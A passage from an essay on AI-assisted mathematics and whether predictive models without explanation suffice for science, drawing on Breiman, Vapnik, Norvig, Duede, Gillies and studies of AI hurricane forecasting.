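Work on explaining the Riemann proof began within a day of its release. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

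1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x*, adjusted so that its expected size is zero, stays below roughly √*x* throughout long stretches of numbers, however far out one goes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum would have to rise above that limit somewhere in those stretches. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second step rules out. So there are none to the left either.

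The last two steps use well-understood mathematics. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, for which people have an analogy but no explanation. Decades ago Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. To put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve, he built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point is a zero repeated five times, there can be at most 20 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to Maier, Claude's idea was to imitate one with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 links.

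Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been using several AI models to help write a guide in the style of classical number theory. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which corresponds to the first step. It then reduces the inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright.

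*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a shorter derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite. It too leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. A mathematician can now read why the bound implies the hypothesis, but still has to rely on the Lean code to be sure that the bound holds.

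## The case for prediction and usefulness without understanding

A mathematician who cites a theorem without following its proof can still rely on the proof if a computer has checked it, but a forecaster who uses a neural network can rely only on the network's record of accurate predictions. Some statisticians and computer scientists think scientists should value such records more than explanations, because anyone can check a prediction, while a convincing explanation may be wrong.

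### Breiman's two cultures of statistics

Leo Breiman worked as a freelance consultant for 13 years before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box. Inputs such as a patient's test results go in at one side, and a response, such as whether the patient survives, comes out at the other. Most statisticians, in Breiman's account, begin by assuming what is inside the box, for example

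response = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (input 1) + *b*₂ × (input 2) + … + random noise

Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians practised *data modelling*, in which they use data to estimate the numbers *b* in a model, then read those numbers as facts about nature. The other 2% practised *algorithmic modelling*, which treats the process that generates the data as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases well.

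Breiman mainly objects that a fitted formula describes the model's mechanism, and describes nature's only if the two are alike. In one study of university salaries, a statistician used such a formula to relate salary to gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a formula like that could have produced the salaries.

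When a formula uses five of 30 available inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and often many of the resulting formulas predict almost equally well. One might use inputs 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and another 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22. Breiman calls this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A reader can understand each formula completely and still have no reason to believe one over the others.

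Breiman's best example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a data model that doctors find easy to read, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. In the regression, measurements 7 and 11 appeared most important. But a regression that used only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than predicting that everyone survives.

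To see what the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one measurement at a time and recorded how many more mistakes the forest made. Scrambling measurement 12 or 17 added the most mistakes. A forest that received either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time, and adding the other didn't help, because the two rise and fall together. Breiman concludes that the goal of statistics is "not interpretability, but accurate information", and that the more accurate model is usually the better source of it.

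The data set is small, and the gap between the two methods is about eight patients. It is also unclear what "important" means. Scrambling shows that the forest uses measurement 12, but the measurement could be a cause of death or only a sign of it. The statistician Brad Efron raises this question in a published reply, where he also objects that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. Any method that reads addresses correctly is good enough for the post office, but the hepatitis study was also meant to help doctors understand the disease.

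David Cox, who invented one of the standard data models that Breiman criticises, also replied. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box can be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in flood forecasting a few hours ahead. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions. For example, no record of past predictions covers how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, likewise thinks that Breiman overemphasised prediction.

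### Vapnik and Varoquaux on doing without the true model

Vladimir Vapnik, a pioneer of machine learning theory, defended a similar position on mathematical grounds. It is a form of *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are tools we should judge by how well they predict. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998), Vapnik distinguishes imitating the process that produces the data, which requires only good predictions, from identifying it, which requires a function close to the true one. He advises against solving a more general problem as a step toward the one that matters.

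The hepatitis records show why predicting deaths can be easier than explaining them. Measurements 12 and 17 nearly always agree, so a formula could use either one, or their average, and predict about equally well. For the same reason, a doctor can't tell from these records which measurement is closer to the cause of death, however many formulas they try.

Vapnik could also prove things about predictions without assuming a true model. A *support vector machine* sorts cases into two classes by drawing the boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. The examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, fix its position. When a boundary separates the training examples perfectly, Breiman reports, Vapnik's theorem says that

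expected error on new cases ≤ expected number of support vectors / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of training examples. With 1,001 examples and an average of 50 support vectors, the expected error is at most 5%. The theorem requires no knowledge of how nature sorts the cases. It does require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, which is the condition that Cox's X-ray example breaks.

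Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher who has also worked on physics and brain imaging, goes further in the slides *Revisiting models and uncertainty with AI*, arguing that "black-box phenomenological data models are good for science". Researchers usually reason from data by building a model from theoretical ingredients, such as "attention" or "intelligence", then fitting it and interpreting its numbers. If the ingredients are wrong, the fitted numbers may be meaningless. When 70 teams of brain-imaging experts analysed the same data, they reached qualitatively different findings. Predictions are safer to reason from because anyone can check them without first agreeing on the ingredients. An earlier abstract, *AI as statistical methods for imperfect theories*, adds that science has often progressed by reasoning about what its models failed to predict.

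Varoquaux's historical examples include the planet Vulcan. Astronomers in the 19th century noticed that Mercury strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers had found Neptune by the same kind of reasoning, and some observers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. So an excellent explanatory theory can also mislead people outside the range where they have tested it.

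These are good reasons to distrust untested explanations, but they don't show that a black box supplies a better one. Varoquaux largely accepts this. A predictive model can show what would happen if something were changed only if it extrapolates far enough and uses the right variables. Suppose doctors give a treatment mostly to very sick patients. A model may then learn that treated patients do badly, which is correct but a terrible basis for deciding whom to treat. Varoquaux shows that in such cases the model that scores better on ordinary data can be worse at estimating the treatment's effect.

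### Chomsky and Norvig on scientific success

At an MIT symposium in 2011, someone asked Noam Chomsky about the success of statistical models of language. He answered that the field had adopted a notion of success new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". Norvig replies at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* and sides mostly with Breiman.

Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the aim of science, but thinks it is evidence that a model has got something right. Readable theories can be inaccurate. The spelling rule "I before E" gives the right order about 79% of the time in a very large sample of English. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "ancient". Norvig sees a similar problem in Chomsky's theory of grammar. It treats dropping pronouns as a setting that is on in Spanish and off in English,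 but English speakers drop pronouns too.

Norvig also tests an argument Chomsky made in 1957. Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had encountered neither before. He took this to show that a model based on word frequencies could not distinguish the two. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published before 1955, and it gave Chomsky's sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

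Norvig went through recent issues of Science and Cell and the 2010 Nobel Prizes to show that accurate description has always been part of science. Every item seemed to be more about accurate modelling than insight, though Norvig admits to a possible bias. This survey is the weakest part of the reply, because the one abstract Norvig quotes in full describes work that relied on theory. The researchers matched an electrode to the energy levels of the materials in a display, and they needed theory to know that this match was worth achieving.

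Another of Norvig's examples supports Chomsky's side. If each of *n* judges on the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other judge, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. A table that lists the answers for zero to nine judges makes the same predictions for the current court. But if Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would give 45, while the table would have no entry. Norvig accepts that the formula is more useful in that case.

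They therefore agree that algorithmic models describe what happens without explaining why. They disagree about whether language has a simple explanation. Norvig thinks languages are products of evolution and cultural change, too messy to describe with a few settings. If he is right, a linguist who insists on a simple theory will get a false one. Even so, linguists might hope for more than an accurate model. Misra and Mahowald's experiments on the phrase "a beautiful five days" produced a hypothesis about how children learn by changing a network's training text, not by improving its score.

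### A track record as a reason to believe

People who rely on predictions need some reason to believe them. According to *reliabilism*, a philosophical theory that goes back to Alvin Goldman's work in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree in front of them without knowing anything about the retina.

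In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of an opaque computer simulation if they have enough signs that it is reliable. These signs include a history of successes, tests of whether the program does what its designers intended, checks that small changes don't greatly alter the results, and the judgement of experts.

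Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on a network but argues that good results on test data aren't enough to justify it. Training often produces many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. In many domains, extreme events are also common enough to matter but too varied for any test set to cover. Scientists would normally look inside a model to see where it will fail, but they can't do this with an opaque network.

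One could defend relying on opaque networks by pointing out that scientists trust instruments without understanding them. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. Duede replies that a physical process tied what Galileo saw to what was in the sky. Similarly, in a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. A network's output depends on a mathematical function that training happened to produce, and no law of physics makes that function match the world. Computer simulations also lack this physical link, but people can justify the equations and methods they use.

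Trust in experts doesn't justify trust in opaque networks either. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is reasonable only because somebody has a proof. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them.

Duede's point about instruments is mainly about knowing their limits. Every mercury thermometer fails below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, so people had to discover this limit only once. But each network has its own limits, which may change whenever engineers retrain it. This objection is weaker against Durán and Formanek than against someone who looks only at test scores, because their list includes deliberate attempts to disrupt the system. Duede also expects experiments on networks to provide a new kind of justification.

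### Knowledge-how and knowledge with a rationale

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), the philosopher Donald Gillies offers a way to divide the cases. Gilbert Ryle called the ability to do something well *knowledge-how*. A child can speak grammatically without being able to state any grammar, and a witty person can't give a recipe for jokes. We test whether someone has knowledge-how by asking them to perform. By this standard, networks that translate or play Go have it.

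*Knowledge with a rationale* also requires an explanation that has support of its own. Gillies borrows an example from Leibniz. People in the ancient world had overwhelming evidence that day always turns to night and back within 24 hours, because they had all seen it happen. But the rule fails in Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, where the sun does not set in midsummer. Astronomers who know how the Earth turns can say where the rule fails. They also have evidence for their explanation from things that seem unrelated to sunrise, such as tides and pendulums, which support the same theory of motion.

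Gillies uses this example against the journalist Chris Anderson, who wrote in 2008 that with enough data "correlation supersedes causation". More data would not have helped the ancients. Hardly anyone lived where the rule breaks down, so recording more sunrises could have made them more confident in a false rule.

Knowledge-how is often all that people need. Gillies points out that we already rely on human experts who can't explain many of their skills. But some decisions come with a duty to give reasons. An employer could train a network on past hiring decisions and let it choose among new applicants. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* argues that even if the network imitated earlier selectors perfectly, it could not provide reasons for a rejection if the applicant went to court, and it might have learned the selectors' prejudices along with their skill.

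### Hurricanes inside and outside the record

Weather is a favourable case for relying on a track record, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, as AFP (November 2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people about an extra day to prepare. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (September 2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

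A family deciding whether to leave the coast needs to know where the storm will go, not why it will go there. A forecast like this doesn't explain the storm, as Beisbart argued, but it would be absurd to ignore it for that reason.

There is also evidence that such models have learned more than how to match past weather maps. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam experimented on Pangu-Weather, a network trained on past weather. They started from average conditions, added a disturbance and watched how the network's forecast developed:

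- They heated one part of the tropics steadily. The winds nearby changed as a classic theory of the tropical atmosphere says they should, and waves spread towards the poles.
- They disturbed the winter jet stream over the North Pacific, and realistic storms with fronts developed.
- They changed the pressure pattern without changing the wind. Within about six hours the two had adjusted to each other.
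- They placed a weak low-pressure area in the subtropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below its surroundings, and not at all if they removed the moisture from the air.

None of these situations resembles the training data, so memorised weather can't easily explain the results. The last experiment also makes networks look less different from simulations. Meteorologists can't switch off the heat from condensing water inside a network, as they can in a simulation, but they can dry out the air in its input and see what happens. Hakim and Masanam suggest using such models to test ideas quickly before running expensive simulations. But Hakim and Masanam could tell which responses were right only because meteorologists already had a theory of them. The experiments taught people about the network but have not yet taught them anything new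 about hurricanes.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for the limits of a similar model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data don't contain it. They trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, including one on all the data and another on data without the strong storms (categories 3 to 5). They then tested the versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

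The version trained without strong storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It did about as well as the others on global weather overall, so its average score hid the failure, as we would expect from Duede's argument. Versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin did better. They had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently by drawing on what they had learned from other oceans.

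Both studies can be right, because a network may respond realistically to many unfamiliar disturbances and still fail on storms more intense than any in its training data. The studies also tested different networks, and newer ones may extrapolate better, but a forecaster can't assume that they do. Like Nova Zembla, hurricanes stronger than any on record provide almost no data, and a mistake in forecasting one could kill many people. The equations in a conventional simulation apply to such storms too, even if the simulation solves them imperfectly.

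### Debts, illusions and backlogs

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls the gap left by unexplained answers *intellectual debt*. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he compares AI to drugs that doctors prescribe before anyone knows how they work, such as aspirin, which people took for decades before scientists could explain its effects. Like financial debt, intellectual debt can be worth taking on, and scientists may later find the missing explanations. Zittrain worries most about how the debt accumulates. One unexplained system may be harmless, but when many of them feed into one another, nobody can predict how they will interact or trace a failure to its source.

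The debt seems to be growing. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched for 255 techniques in the titles and abstracts of scientific publications and found 4.9 million that mentioned at least one. They report that methods aimed at prediction are displacing methods aimed at understanding, even in health and social science, where researchers used to insist on readable models. Since 2022, researchers have also come to rely on commercial models whose data and workings are secret. The count is rough because it classifies publications by technique, not by the researchers' aim. For example, it treats logistic regression as a tool for understanding, though Breiman's hepatitis case shows that people also use it to predict.

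I think aspirin was well worth using before anyone knew how it worked, but this obvious reply to Zittrain helps the case for networks less than it seems to. Doctors can give a drug to a randomly chosen group of patients, compare them with patients who didn't get it, and learn what the drug does even if they don't know how. A network's record usually shows only that its predictions came true while people carried on as before, which is little evidence of what will happen if they act differently.

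Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett fear that scientists who rely on AI could produce more while understanding less, and not notice. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) describes three ways these scientists could overestimate what they know. Because a tool predicts a phenomenon well, they may think they understand it more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool is objective, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

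This warning is based on research into how people think. Messeri and Crockett did not measure how often the illusion occurs among scientists who use AI. Breiman would add that readable models cause the same illusion. The people who accepted the salary study could read every number in its formula, which probably made it more convincing. Some researchers have also used a black box to question their own understanding, as when they used Centaur to find choices that a neat psychological rule predicted incorrectly. So researchers can avoid the illusion, but only if they look for what they have missed.

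Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, offer some evidence of how AI affects research in practice. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

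Scientists with more good hypotheses than they can test are better off than those with none. The figures are also the scientists' own impressions, and they don't show whether the extra hypotheses are any good. But a backlog makes explanations more valuable. Suppose a network proposes 1,000 molecules as possible drugs and a laboratory can test 50. If chemists know that a drug of this type has to fit a certain pocket in a protein, they can rule out every molecule that is too large without testing it. With only the network's ranking, they have to start at the top and work down.

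### When a good record is enough

One key question in the workshop slides *AI for Science* (2026) is when prediction is enough and when science requires explanation. Prediction is usually enough for a hurricane forecast three days ahead, because the storm resembles many earlier ones, everyone soon learns whether the forecast was right, and evacuating a town doesn't change the storm's path.

If any of these conditions fails, the missing explanation makes the system less useful even to someone who cares only about results. The system's record does not apply to a storm stronger than any in the training data. Nobody can check a forecast for 2080 in time to know whether to trust it. And if doctors change a patient's treatment because of a prediction, they change the outcome that the network predicted, as they would have done with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

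Explanations also help people repair a system. Xia could diagnose the readable river model's failure at Blackwater Creek, but not the networks' failures there.

An experiment can sometimes replace an explanation. If a randomised trial shows that a drug saves lives, doctors can prescribe it to similar patients without knowing why it works. Explanations are most needed where no such trial is possible. Nobody can run one on the climate of 2080 or on a hurricane that has never occurred, so forecasters have to use what they know about air and water to judge whether a network's prediction is believable.
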